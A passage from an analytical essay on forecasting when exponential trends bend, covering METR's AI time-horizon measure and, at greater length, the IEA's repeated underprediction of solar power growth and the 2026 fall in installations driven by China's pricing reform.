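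But Ge and colleagues also claimed that the inflection point had already passed, and *Position*, a later version for the ICML machine-learning conference, kept that claim. The fit alone could not support it. When METR's researchers introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), they had warned that without evidence of levelling off it was "essentially impossible to predict when or if it will plateau".

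### How well is the time horizon measured?

A bend in a graph may come from the measuring scale rather than the thing being measured. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) checked METR's scale by reanalysing the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes a human makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that relationship from the data instead.

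They found it close to METR's assumption over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was not much harder for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's graph. Their version also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard method, by all twelve scores they used.

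This makes short stretches of the curve hard to interpret, but it doesn't overturn the trend. Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the exponential growth, and their own estimates of each model's general ability, suitably rescaled, nearly matched METR's graph. It doesn't strengthen the case for the sigmoid either, because that case depends mainly on models with horizons above 30 minutes, where the scale is close to regular. The longest tasks take about 30 hours, and nobody knows how difficulty will rise with length beyond that. If it rises more steeply, the graph could flatten even while AI keeps improving at the same pace.

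The individual estimates are also uncertain, especially the highest ones. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 using only tasks that had never been public, and it fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. A few research-engineering tasks accounted for nearly all of the difference. In another check, METR counted the model as succeeding at every task shorter than 15 minutes. This raised its success rate but lowered its estimated horizon to 9 hours, because the fitted curve relating success to task length became steeper. All of these figures would still have exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling, but none is precise enough to reveal a 10% slowdown.

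### Deducing the bend from the mechanism

The second form of the view doesn't depend on finding a slowdown in the data. For an epidemic in a population of P people who mix at random, new infections begin to fall once about

P(1 − 1/R₀)

people have been infected, where R₀ is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R₀ is 2, that is half the population, and if R₀ is 3, it is two thirds. So even a large error in R₀ changes the answer by only a third, whereas a sigmoid fitted to early cases can miss by a factor of ten or more.

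This kind of forecast needs a known cause, a measurable limit, no foreseeable substitute and a judgement about who would pay for further progress.

Knowing the cause means knowing how strongly the trend responds to it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, attempt this for METR's measure. They assume that the time horizon depends on the computing power used for training, multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and that algorithms improve as companies spend more computing power on experiments. Both the horizon and computing power had grown at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. It follows from the model that

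growth rate of horizon = c × growth rate of computing power,

where c is a constant. If growth in computing power halves, growth in the horizon halves too. They checked one part of this on two families of models, each trained with similar methods at different sizes. Horizon rose with computing power roughly as the theory requires, though with some levelling off at the top, and they do not regard the evidence as decisive.

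"AI will run short of electricity" becomes a forecast only when somebody estimates how much electricity is available and how fast AI's use of it is growing. The estimate of the limit can be rough. Exponential growth makes early curve-fitting unreliable, but it also means that a large error in the limit changes the date only a little, provided that the growth rate holds. A driver that doubles every year and stands at 1/32 of its limit will reach it in five years. If the true limit is twice as high, it will take six.

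This view may not hold. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) modelled the spread of COVID-19 in Spain and concluded that nobody could calculate the turning point with certainty before it arrived, because small changes in behaviour decided whether the outbreak would grow or shrink. They recommend giving probabilities for different outcomes instead of a date.

Whitfill and colleagues base their limit on OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computing power, which imply slower growth from about 2028. On that path, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, four years later than the old trend suggests. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Progress slows in their forecast but does not stop, and anyone can check early whether the slowdown is coming by watching OpenAI's spending.

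The requirement that there be no substitute is the hardest to meet. An engineer who calculated the top speed of a propeller aircraft could have been right about propellers but badly wrong about the airspeed record, because turbojets would fly faster. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no substitute. In their main model, computing power limits progress in algorithms, so AI systems can't speed up AI research without more of it. If that is wrong, the bend may never come. They also assume that past growth was steady, which looks weaker now that Moss estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months in METR's newer data, instead of seven. Unless computing power sped up to match, something else was driving the horizon's growth.

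Finally, a trend continues only if someone is willing to pay for the next improvement. In an essay arguing for extrapolation, Astral Codex Ten grants that an engineer could have worked out the ramjet's top speed and that an economist could have predicted that no country would fund a successor. Willingness to pay is harder to measure than a melting point or a population. It can also change quickly with a war, a rival or a fall in price, so a forecaster who gets the physics right can still misjudge it.

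Anyone can name a cause and a limit for a trend after it has stopped. We can use the histories of solar power, shale, processor clock frequency, airliner speed and genome sequencing to test whether people did so beforehand. A fair test also has to count the limits that people announced just as confidently but the trend passed.

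## How the IEA underpredicted solar power for two decades

Solar power repeatedly grew past the level where forecasters expected it to settle. In 2000 the IEA projected that the world would have 18 GW of solar capacity by 2020 (Kurmelovs 2021, *Insanely cheap energy*). The world actually had 710 GW, about 39 times as much.

Solar power had been growing rapidly for years by 2010, but the IEA's main scenario at the time, the New Policies Scenario, projected only 110 GW of capacity for 2020 and 197 GW for 2025. Voronoi's *Global Solar PV Capacity Was 12× a 2010 IEA Projection for 2025* (2026) compares these figures with counts by the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA). The 2015 edition of the *World Energy Outlook* projected 1,405 GW for 2050. The world already had 1,610 GW by 2023, according to Evans and Viisainen's *Solar surge will send coal power tumbling by 2030, IEA data reveals*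 (2024).

| IEA projection made in | Quantity | Projected | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Total capacity, 2020 | 18 GW | 710 GW |
| 2010 | Total capacity, 2015 | 57 GW | 222 GW |
| 2010 | Total capacity, 2020 | 110 GW | 710 GW |
| 2010 | Total capacity, 2025 | 197 GW | 2,383 GW |
| Early 2016 | Added during 2016 | 50 GW | 74 GW |
| 2018 | Added during 2025 | 90–100 GW | Over 600 GW |

ScienceAlert reported the projection for 2016, and Timperley (2017) gives the outcome in *IEA*. The 2018 range is inferred from pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018), which reported that the IEA expected yearly additions to decline steadily to 90 GW by 2035. The actual figure for 2025 comes from the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). Agencies count solar capacity differently (IRENA puts the 2025 additions at 510 GW), but these differences are far too small to explain the errors.

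### Hoekstra's chart

A chart by Auke Hoekstra, of Eindhoven University of Technology, made this record famous. A thick black line shows how much solar capacity the world added each year. Thinner lines show the IEA's projections, one for each edition of the *Outlook*. Each projection starts at the latest actual figure and runs roughly level or slopes down. A year later the black line has climbed, so the next projection starts higher, but it follows the same pattern.

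24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth?* (2017) quotes Hoekstra as saying that every edition since 2002 had "assumed the sector would hardly grow or even contract". According to pv magazine USA, the projection in almost every edition was already wrong in its first year. These first-year errors are better evidence of a faulty method than the huge errors for 2025, because each concerns a different year and the IEA could see each one before it published the next edition.

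A level line looks like an assumption that things will go on as before. In fact it means that growth slows sharply. If total capacity is C and the world adds a fixed amount a every year, the growth rate in year n is

a / (C + (n − 1)a),

which shrinks every year because the total keeps getting bigger. At the end of 2017 the world had 386 GW of solar power, having added 97 GW that year. The next table shows what happens if it adds 97 GW every year from then on.

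| Year | Total at start of year | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 386 GW | 25% |
| 2023 | 871 GW | 11% |
| 2028 | 1,356 GW | 7% |
| 2035 | 2,035 GW | 5% |

Solar capacity grew tenfold between 2010 and 2017, or about 39% a year. A 2018 forecast of level annual additions therefore implied that the growth rate would fall by more than two thirds within about five years.

*Why solar keeps being underestimated* (Creutzig, 2017) reports that the IEA assumed solar growth of 16% to 32% a year in its projections between 1998 and 2010, but actual growth averaged 38%. Growth of 38% a year multiplies capacity by 25 in a decade, while half that rate, 19%, multiplies it by 5.7.

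### Was solar an isolated failure?

In a 2025 study in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews*, Gabriel Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland compared every *Outlook* from 1993 to 2022 with what happened. They separated scenarios that extend current policy from scenarios that start with a goal, such as meeting the Paris Agreement's target, and work out how to reach it.

The IEA's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, according to three of the researchers in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*. In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke (2025) examined their data and found that this holds for the current-policy scenarios. World energy demand rose in an almost straight line, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic. Projecting a similar increase every year works well for something that grows this steadily.

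The goal-based scenarios were less accurate on demand, because the IEA projected that it would level off from about 2020, but it kept rising. They also projected too little solar power, even though they assumed far more climate policy than governments had adopted. In the 2022 net-zero scenario, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, but the world already added 593 GW in 2024.

The IEA overpredicted nuclear power. Actual output was below every goal-based scenario after 2010. The 2006 to 2008 editions also projected a huge increase in coal power, though the IEA had substantially reduced that projection by 2010. So the agency did not underestimate growth in general.

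The LUT researchers are not neutral. Christian Breyer, one of the three, has criticised the IEA's solar figures for years, and the group envisages 63.4 terawatts (TW, thousands of gigawatts) of solar capacity, four times the highest figure in any IEA scenario. That matters when assessing their claims about 2050, but hardly when comparing old projections with the capacity built since.

### Did other forecasters do better?

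BloombergNEF, which sells market analysis to energy investors, made much more accurate forecasts one year ahead. From 2011 its forecasts of the next year's installations were about 10% too low on average, and from 2019 about 15% too low, according to pv magazine India's *Global solar installations could reach 1 TW next year* (2025). They were too high in only three years. Jenny Chase, the firm's lead solar analyst, told the journalist David Roberts that one was 2018, after "a bit of a moment of over-enthusiasm".

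BloombergNEF's longer forecasts were much worse. In 2021 it expected the world to add 222 GW in 2023, as PV Tech's *Solar deployment to reach 191GW in 2021* (2021) reported. The world added 444 GW, exactly double, according to the firm's own count in Green Building Africa's *BloombergNEF solar PV outlook bullish*. Early in 2022 Chase forecast total capacity of about 3.4 TW in 2030, but the world had already reached 3 TW by mid-2026. Wood Mackenzie, another research firm, expected in 2019 that installations would peak at 120 to 125 GW a year through 2024, but BloombergNEF counted 599 GW in 2024.

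Greenpeace came closer than the IEA on total capacity. CleanTechnica's *Greenpeace Aces Renewable Energy Forecasts. Surprised?* (2015) reports that the consultancy Meister Consultants Group compared old scenarios with the outcome and found Greenpeace's 2010 scenario the most accurate for solar power. Actual capacity was still nearly double what Greenpeace had projected. Greenpeace had also assumed sweeping changes in policy, so it did better partly because it picked the right assumption.

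Simple extrapolation did surprisingly well. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extended the exponential trend when the world had 7 to 15 GW of solar capacity. Depending on the base year, this gave 448 GW for 2019 or 1,120 GW for 2020, according to Fortune (2020). The IEA's figures at the time were 633 GW for 2019 and a forecast 770 GW for 2020. The outcome fell within Kurzweil's range, though the range was wide.

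Some solar forecasts have been too high. In 1990 the US EIA expected solar power to supply nearly 0.7% of American electricity by 2010, but the actual share was 0.07%. According to Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*, the agency then made the opposite error. In 2010 it forecast a share of 0.03% for 2035, but within a decade the actual share was about fifty times that. The long run of underpredictions began only once solar was growing fast.

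Correcting for past errors can also go wrong. In March 2025, pv magazine India took BloombergNEF's solar forecast of 662 GW for that year, raised it by the firm's average shortfall, and got 729 to 761 GW. The IEA later counted somewhat more than 600 GW. Even though the IEA tends to count a little less than BloombergNEF, the corrected forecast was probably too high and the original closer.

### Why the projections were too low

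The IEA explained its reasoning in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?* (2019). Annual solar additions had been growing by 27% a year. At that pace they would pass 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030, more than six times the total power capacity the world added in 2015. The IEA thought this implausible, partly because the policies of the US, EU, Japan, China and India together called for only about 70 GW a year.

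The extrapolation the IEA rejected was far more accurate than the scenario it preferred. Growth of 27% a year from 97 GW in 2017 gives 199 GW in 2020, which was about 40% too high, and 656 GW in 2025, which was within 10% of the outcome. The extrapolated figure for 2030 now looks out of reach, so the IEA may still prove right that growth could not continue at that pace, although it was wrong about how soon that pace would end.

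#### Policy

Governments repeatedly adopted policies that the IEA's scenarios left out. In 2008 China set a target of 1.8 GW of solar power by 2020. By the end of 2016 it had raised the target to 105 GW, so any scenario based on the first target would have been far too low.

But policy alone can't explain the size of the error. In the 2018 *Outlook*, assuming that governments would renew expiring policies raised projected yearly installations in 2040 by about half. Assuming the much stronger policies of the Sustainable Development Scenario roughly doubled them again, according to graphs discussed in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* by the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey. By 2025 the world was installing at least six times what the New Policies Scenario implied, so even the strongest policies would have closed only part of the gap. Those policies implied about 120 GW a year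 across the five leading regions up to 2030, while China alone added nearly 370 GW in 2025.

Koomey also objects to the IEA's assumption that installations would stop rising unless governments did more. If policy had driven all the past growth, Koomey argues, keeping the same policies should have kept that growth going.

#### Costs

Each doubling of the total number of panels ever made has cut their cost by roughly 20–25%. Even if installations had stayed at 97 GW a year, total capacity would have doubled twice between 2017 and 2029, making panels 36% to 44% cheaper. Koomey asks why annual purchases would not have risen as the price fell.

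There is good evidence that the IEA overestimated the cost of solar power. The Energy Watch Group, a campaigning network of scientists and parliamentarians, found that the industry had already reached the costs that the 2015 *Outlook* gave for 2025 to 2040 (pv magazine, *IEA renewables forecast "inadequately low" includes "serious errors" says NGO*, 2015). In 2016 the analyst Tim Buckley said that the IEA expected the cost of a complete solar system to fall by 4% a year, while he expected 5–10% (Evans, *How have the IEA's renewable forecasts changed?*, 2016). Over ten years, a fall of 4% a year cuts the cost by about a third, and a fall of 10% a year cuts it by nearly two thirds. Creutzig adds that modellers were too optimistic about the costs of rival technologies, which made solar look worse by comparison.

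Forecasters outside the IEA also overestimated solar costs. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecasts investment costs statistically and finds that 85% of the scenarios from the UN climate panel's database have higher solar costs than its median forecast.

The IEA answered that low costs don't guarantee sales. In 2017 electricity from new onshore wind farms was about 30% cheaper than solar power, yet wind installations fell for the second year running, from a record 65 GW in 2015 to 44 GW. This is a good reason not to forecast deployment from cost alone, but it is a weaker defence of level solar projections, because solar installations were rising steeply when the IEA made those projections.

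#### Limits inside the model

Solar panels all produce electricity at the same time of day, so each new one lowers the value of the next. The IEA calculated that once solar supplied more than 10% of India's electricity, this loss of value would outweigh further cost cuts and make solar less competitive with coal after 2030. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) notes that the professional literature, including the IEA's work, generally assumed that intermittency and the need for storage would slow solar down.

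Koomey suspects the IEA's model also contained fixed caps on the share of solar and wind power. He had found such caps in the EIA's model of the US energy system, where they held back wind power even under high carbon taxes. This is only a guess about the IEA, because outsiders can't see how its model works, according to Hoekstra. Any such caps should not have applied so early, because solar power supplied 1.3% of the world's electricity in 2016, and in the IEA's own calculation for India, problems started at about 10%. Chase also thinks the loss of value came later than people expected, because most grids could turn down their gas plants during the day.

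#### Caution and bias

The IEA may prefer to err on the low side because its figures guide governments. PV Tech suggested in 2021 that the agency might have designed its forecasts to be conservative. UTS's *IEA World Energy Outlook critical review 2000-2020* (2020) goes further, finding signs of a consistent bias towards futures that least disrupt the fossil fuel industry. The IEA's figures for nuclear power were too high, so it was not equally cautious about every low-carbon technology, but those figures do fit a preference for large, familiar power stations.

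But Greenpeace and BloombergNEF usually forecast too little solar power as well, even though Greenpeace had no wish to protect fossil fuels and BloombergNEF's clients pay it to be right. A bias at the IEA might explain why its errors were larger than theirs, but forecasters could clearly underpredict solar power without one.

#### China's factories

In 2004 solar modules cost about $4 per watt of capacity, and the price barely changed for four years because subsidies kept demand high. By late 2023 it had fallen to 12.8 cents, Chase told Roberts. She credits Chinese manufacturers, who competed fiercely, kept the whole production chain in one country, and learned to cut fractions of a cent from each step. By 2017 they had 60% of the world's capacity for making solar cells. China was also the biggest buyer and accounted for 75% of the growth in installations over the five years to 2017.

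This expansion explains much of why solar grew so quickly, and hardly anyone in 2000 could have forecast it. But it does little to excuse the IEA's later projections. In 2019 the IEA called China "the engine of solar PV growth", so it knew about the factories and the falling prices, yet it still expected installations to level off. The most likely reason is that it assumed governments had to keep paying for growth, and so gave little weight to how more sales made panels cheaper, which in turn increased sales.

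### The dispute over projections and forecasts

The IEA regularly defends its scenarios by saying they are not forecasts. The 2024 *Outlook* says the scenarios are meant to inform decision-makers, "not to predict how they will act". If governments read that solar power will stagnate under current policies and respond by strengthening those policies, the projection has served its purpose but will look wrong afterwards.

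In response, Hoekstra told pv magazine USA that many people had tried to account for the policy changes and still found the projections very wrong. Policy could explain the whole record only if governments had added large unplanned subsidies every year, and they did not always do so.

Critics also object that people used the figures as forecasts, whatever the IEA called them. The agency described the *Outlook* as the world's most authoritative source of energy projections, and Creutzig notes that climate modellers often calibrated their own scenarios to it. Michael Liebreich, who founded the company that became BloombergNEF, argued that official projections of negligible renewable power deterred serious politicians and investors, which would make low figures partly self-fulfilling. That effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe how fast solar would have grown if the IEA had published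 higher numbers.

The defence does not apply to the IEA's renewables report, which covers roughly the next five years and calls its figures forecasts. These also showed level growth. After the world added a record 153 GW of renewable power of all kinds in 2015, the IEA forecast additions of 148 GW for 2016, 134 GW for 2017 and 131 GW for 2018. Almost 165 GW was added in 2016. Paolo Frankl, who led the agency's renewables division, acknowledged that faster growth was possible, and the IEA had begun publishing an "accelerated case" alongside its main forecast, but the main forecast still showed level growth.

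The IEA's forecasts were too low even for a year that was nearly over. In November 2020, the agency expected the world to add nearly 107 GW of solar power that year (*Forecast overview*, 2020). Six months later, it put the figure at about 135 GW. Some of the error was bad luck, because the pandemic disrupted construction much less than the agency had feared, but luck doesn't explain why its forecasts were almost always too low.

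### The revisions of 2020 to 2022

In the 2020 *Outlook*, the IEA revised its assumptions about the cost of borrowing money to build solar and wind farms. *Exceptional new normal* (Evans, 2021) reports that this change raised projected growth considerably. The increase is some of the best evidence that cost assumptions had contributed to the earlier underpredictions. The IEA also declared solar power the cheapest electricity in history.

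In May 2021 the IEA raised its near-term forecast for wind and solar growth by about 25% from six months earlier, partly because more Chinese developers than expected were building without subsidies. The new forecast exceeded the IEA's own accelerated case. It included 145 GW of new solar power for 2021 and 162 GW for 2022. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* (2021) questioned these figures at the time, and they were again too low. BloombergNEF counted about 183 GW and 252 GW.

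Gabbatiss (2022), in *IEA's renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after 'largest ever' revision*, follows the forecasts of all renewable capacity that the world would add from 2022 to 2026:

| Year of forecast | Expected additions, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,092 GW |
| 2021 | 1,496 GW |
| 2022 | 1,920 GW |

The IEA attributed the last increase to high fossil fuel prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and to the policies that followed, including large new subsidies in the United States. Nobody in 2020 could have been expected to foresee the war. By 2024, the IEA had also raised its projection for solar power in 2050 to more than 16,000 GW, about eleven times what it had projected in 2015.

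In the 2025 *Outlook*, yearly solar additions average about 540 GW up to 2035 in the Current Policies Scenario and reach about 650 GW in the Stated Policies Scenario, which also counts policies announced but not yet adopted. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* notes that 540 GW is close to the 2024 level. The Current Policies Scenario therefore again projects roughly flat additions, though from a far larger base than earlier forecasts. If the world added 540 GW every year, total capacity would grow by about 7% in 2035, compared with more than 25% in 2025.

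This time other forecasters agree that growth is slowing. BloombergNEF expects installations to fall in 2026 for the first time in two decades, according to pv magazine's *Global solar demand on track for first annual decline in two decades* (2026). Chase still expects solar power to outpace her firm's long-range model, because solar power has usually beaten forecasts.

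## The fall in solar installations in 2026

After two decades of underpredictions, most forecasts of solar installations for 2026 now look too high. In November 2026 the IEA estimated that the world would install 547 GW during the year, against 634 GW in 2025, a fall of 14%. BloombergNEF (BNEF) arrived at nearly the same figure after repeated cuts, which Joule Post's *Global Solar Forecast 2026 Cut to 556 GW as China Growth Craters* (2026) lists:

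| Date of BNEF's forecast for 2026 | World | China | Everywhere else |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 649 GW | 341 GW | 308 GW |
| August 2026 | 649 GW | About 311 GW | About 338 GW |
| October 2026 | 584 GW | 271 GW | 313 GW |
| 30 November 2026 | 556 GW | 243 GW | 313 GW |
| *Installed in 2025* | *655 GW* | *383 GW* | *272 GW* |

On these figures, the fall comes entirely from China, which will install 140 GW less than in 2025, while the rest of the world will install 41 GW (15%) more. BNEF's December forecast was 98 GW too high for China but nearly right for the rest of the world. The 2026 totals are still estimates, and Chinese developers finished many projects in the last weeks of both 2024 and 2025, so the final count could change.

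### Why the totals for 2025 differ

Published counts of the solar power added in 2025 run from 511 GW, IRENA's figure in pv magazine Australia's *Global solar additions reached record 511 GW in 2025, says IRENA* (2026), to around 690 GW in IEA PVPS's *Trends in PV Applications 2026* (2026). (IEA PVPS is a research programme on solar power that operates under the IEA.)

Much of the gap comes from whether capacity is measured in direct or alternating current. Panels produce direct current (DC), and an inverter turns it into the alternating current (AC) that the grid uses. Panels seldom reach their full rated output, so developers save money by fitting a smaller inverter. A plant with 1.3 GW of panels and 1 GW of inverters counts as 1.3 GW in DC and 1 GW in AC.

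China's official figure for 2025 installations is 315 GW in AC. The IEA's estimate in DC was nearly 370 GW and BNEF's is 383 GW, while IEA PVPS's *A Snapshot of Global PV Markets 2025* (2026) puts it at 415 GW. The world total can therefore differ by 100 GW depending on which figure is used for China. Agencies also revise their own counts. In April, the IEA's figure for global installations in 2025 was 605 GW, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026). By November, it was 634 GW.

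Forecasters also disagree about when installations last fell. BNEF expects the 2026 fall to be the first in records that go back to 2000, while the IEA expects it to be the first in over a decade. Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026* (2026) reports that the research firm GlobalData expects the first fall since 2018. World installations barely changed in 2018, so a small difference in counting can turn a slight rise that year into a slight fall.

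World totals below are from the IEA, except that BNEF's forecasts are compared with BNEF's own totals. Comparing one agency's forecast with another's total could produce an apparent error of 10% or more even if the forecast was accurate.

### China's new pricing rules

Before June 2025, a new solar farm in China could get a 15- to 20-year contract to sell power at the province's benchmark price for coal power. The IEA's *Renewable electricity* says this gave investors very good returns. In February 2025, the government announced that new projects from June onward would have to compete in auctions for "contracts for difference".

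Under such a contract, the owner sells power at the market price, then receives or pays the difference between that price and an agreed "strike price". If the strike price is 30 and the market price is 20, the owner receives another 10. If the market price is 35, the owner pays back 5. Patel (2026), in Carbon Brief's *Chart*, explains that these contracts cover only a limited amount of capacity, at strike prices far below the old tariffs. Owners of the remaining projects must find their own buyers.

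Developers rushed to finish projects under the old rules, installing 45 GW in April 2025 and 93 GW in May. Installations then fell to 14 GW in June. The slump continued into 2026, with 9 GW installed in March, down 56% from a year earlier, and 10 GW in April, down 79%. State-owned developers typically want a return of 6.5% a year and other developers want 8%, according to Joule Post, and both are postponing projects that no longer offer those returns.

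The rush makes the fall look worse than it is, because some of the panels installed in 2025 would otherwise have gone up in 2026. Averaging the two years removes most of that distortion. BNEF's figures for the two years average 606 GW, about 1% more than the 599 GW it counted for 2024. Installations had grown by 35% between 2023 and 2024, so growth has nearly stopped even after allowing for the rush.

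### Too much power at midday

In Chinese provinces with a lot of solar power, so many panels produce at once that midday electricity prices have collapsed. The old contracts protected developers from these low prices, so developers kept building until the government changed the rules.

When the grid cannot take all the power, operators order some solar panels to switch off. This is called curtailment, and the owner usually loses the sale. In the first half of 2026, China's grid failed to absorb an amount of clean power equal to Mexico's yearly electricity use, according to Radio Farda (2026). Spain had 397 hours of negative electricity prices in the first quarter of 2026, more than a third of the daytime hours, pv magazine reports. In Chile, the risk of curtailment has led developers to cancel large solar projects.

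Analysts disagree about how much of China's slump is due to the glut. BNEF says that major markets are reaching saturation. David Fishman, of the energy consultancy Lantau Group, gave a different explanation in a LinkedIn post that Carbon Brief quoted. He called the talk of falling demand a "major oversimplification" and said that developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed revenue. Banks could learn to do that in a year or two, but a midday glut lasts until there are enough batteries and power lines, or until factories and households use more power at midday.

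Battery storage is growing quickly, but from a low base. BNEF expects the world to add 459 gigawatt-hours in 2026, enough to hold about 50 minutes of peak output from the year's new solar panels.

#### Import measures

In August 2026, the United States announced a minimum price of $0.38 per watt for imported modules and an additional 15% tariff, both to take effect on 4 December. American module prices rose by 35% between July and October, to about three times the European level.

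These measures came too late to explain much of the fall in 2026, though they may hold back American installations in 2027. By contrast, prices were low in Europe, where sellers were clearing stock from cancelled or delayed projects and offering some modules for about 8 euro cents per watt. Panels stayed cheap in most of the world while installations fell, so the fall is weak evidence about whether the cost trend has ended.

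### Who expected a fall

In October 2024 the IEA still expected fixed tariffs and similar payments to be the main way of paying for large renewable projects up to 2030. China's announcement four months later overturned that assumption. BNEF reacted slowly. In the first quarter of 2025 it projected that installations could reach 753 GW in 2026, and its outlook for 2030 was most optimistic in mid-2025, after the announcement.

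By the end of 2025, the leading forecasters all expected solar installations to fall in 2026. SaurEnergy's *Solar In 2026* compares three of their forecasts. pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026) reports a forecast that SolarPower Europe, an industry association, published in June 2026.

| Forecaster | Date | Forecast for 2026 | Change from its figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
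| BNEF | Early 2025 | 753 GW | +8% |
| IEA | October 2025 | 540 GW | −8% |
| S&P Global | Late 2025 | 660 GW | −5% |
| BNEF | December 2025 | 649 GW | −1% |
| SolarPower Europe | June 2026 | 612 GW | −8% |

The IEA's forecast of 540 GW is close to its latest estimate of 547 GW, but two errors partly cancelled out. It underestimated installations in 2025, at 585 GW instead of 634 GW, and it expected a much smaller fall in 2026. Casey (2026) reports in *World adds 664GW of solar PV in 2025*, however, that SolarPower Europe allowed for a fall of 25% in its low scenario.

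Forecasters mostly gave the right reason for the fall. The IEA, BNEF and S&P Global all named China's pricing reform in 2025. S&P Global expected Chinese installations to fall by a third, from about 300 GW to about 200 GW (AC), which is close to BNEF's latest estimate of 37%. S&P Global overestimated the world total because it expected more growth elsewhere. BNEF also pointed to curtailment and low prices in Spain and Brazil, according to Energy Connects' *Global Solar Growth Set to Slow for First Time, BNEF Says* (2025). Another reason, cuts to US support, has had less visible effect so far, since total installations outside China rose.

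Some people were less worried. PV Tech's *Strong fundamentals, solar baseload and balcony PV will define 2026, says Woodmac* reports Wood Mackenzie's view that solar demand would "remain strong in 2026". A reader commenting on pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025), which covered the IEA's October forecast, said that the agency had been wrong every year. The reader predicted 8 to 9 terawatts of new solar power by the end of 2030, which would require more than 1,500 GW a year. The reader had a fair point about the IEA's record, but that record contained no information about China's new rules.

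### Correcting a forecast for past errors

One way to correct a forecast is to raise it by its maker's average past shortfall, and the 2026 forecasts provide a test of this method. BNEF's average shortfall has been about 10% since 2011 and 15% since 2019. There is no comparable average for the IEA, so the table uses its error for 2025, for which it forecast 585 GW and later counted 634 GW.

| Forecast for 2026 | Original | Raised by | Corrected | Latest estimate | Original error | Corrected error |
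|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BNEF, December 2025 | 649 GW | 10% | 714 GW | 556 GW | 17% too high | 28% too high |
| BNEF, December 2025 | 649 GW | 15% | 746 GW | 556 GW | 17% too high | 34% too high |
| IEA, October 2025 | 540 GW | 8% | 585 GW | 547 GW | 1% too low | 7% too high |

The correction made every forecast worse, and using the 15% figure doubled BNEF's error. China is only part of the reason. BNEF's original forecast for the rest of the world was within 2% of the actual total. Raising it by 10% gives 339 GW, which is 8% too high, even though installations outside China grew strongly.

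The same correction also overshot for 2025, while BNEF's original forecast for that year came within about 1% of its eventual count. BNEF may have already removed some of its old bias, in which case adding its average past error corrects for that part twice.

The correction would have improved forecasts in most years of the 2010s, so two bad years don't prove that it was a poor policy. But it depends on the causes of the old errors continuing. Governments had kept adding support that forecasters left out, and in 2025 China, the largest market, withdrew it. A forecaster who knew that had good reason to drop the correction for China before installations began to fall.

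BNEF wrote in November that "2026 is the year when the forecasts turn out to have been too optimistic". Chase had said in December 2025 that Chinese growth could not continue at its old pace. She also said that the predicted 1% decline was well within the firm's 10% margin of error, but the latest estimate is outside that margin.

### A pause, a plateau or the bend of a sigmoid

BNEF and the IEA both expect installations to grow slowly from 2027 and only return to about their 2025 level by 2030, when BNEF forecasts 658 GW and the IEA 632 GW. The IEA's forecast total for 2026 to 2031 averages 600 GW a year (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*). But SolarPower Europe warned in June against mistaking the decline for a structural slowdown.

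The yearly figures for 2027 and 2028 should help to show whether the fall is a pause or a plateau. If it is a pause, growth would return to something like its earlier pace (the IEA first estimated the 2025 rise at about 12%). If it is a plateau, installations would rise slowly back towards the IEA's figure for 2030, which requires growth of 3.7% a year.

If yearly installations follow a sigmoid, they flatten out into the plateau just described. If total capacity follows a logistic curve instead, yearly installations peak at the inflection point, when capacity is half its ceiling, and then shrink. The world had about 2,800 GW at the end of 2025, so if the inflection point fell in the middle of that year, the ceiling would be around 5,000 GW.

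| What happens | Installed in 2027 | Installed in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause, then 12% growth a year | 613 GW | 686 GW |
| Plateau, on the way to 632 GW in 2030 | 567 GW | 588 GW |
| Total capacity follows a logistic curve | About 490 GW | About 370 GW |

The logistic row is a rough guide, because a curve with that ceiling implies early growth of 67% a year, much faster than solar power grew in the 2010s. A real slowdown would probably be more gradual, with installations somewhat below 547 GW in both years.

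Installations in 2027 may not show whether the fall is a pause or a plateau, because the two scenarios differ by only 46 GW that year and the IEA revised its count for 2025 by 29 GW within months. By 2028 the gap is about 100 GW. A 2028 total above roughly 640 GW would suggest a pause, and one between 550 and 640 GW would suggest a plateau.

China's figure also matters because the world total could recover even if China's installations don't. If installations elsewhere keep growing by 15% a year and China stays at 243 GW, the world will install about 657 GW in 2028, slightly more than BNEF counted for 2025. China's solar industry association expects the country to install 265 to 300 GW in 2028, measured in AC, according to TaiyangNews' *CPIA*. Even the top of that range is below the 315 GW installed in 2025.

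## US shale oil and gas against government projections

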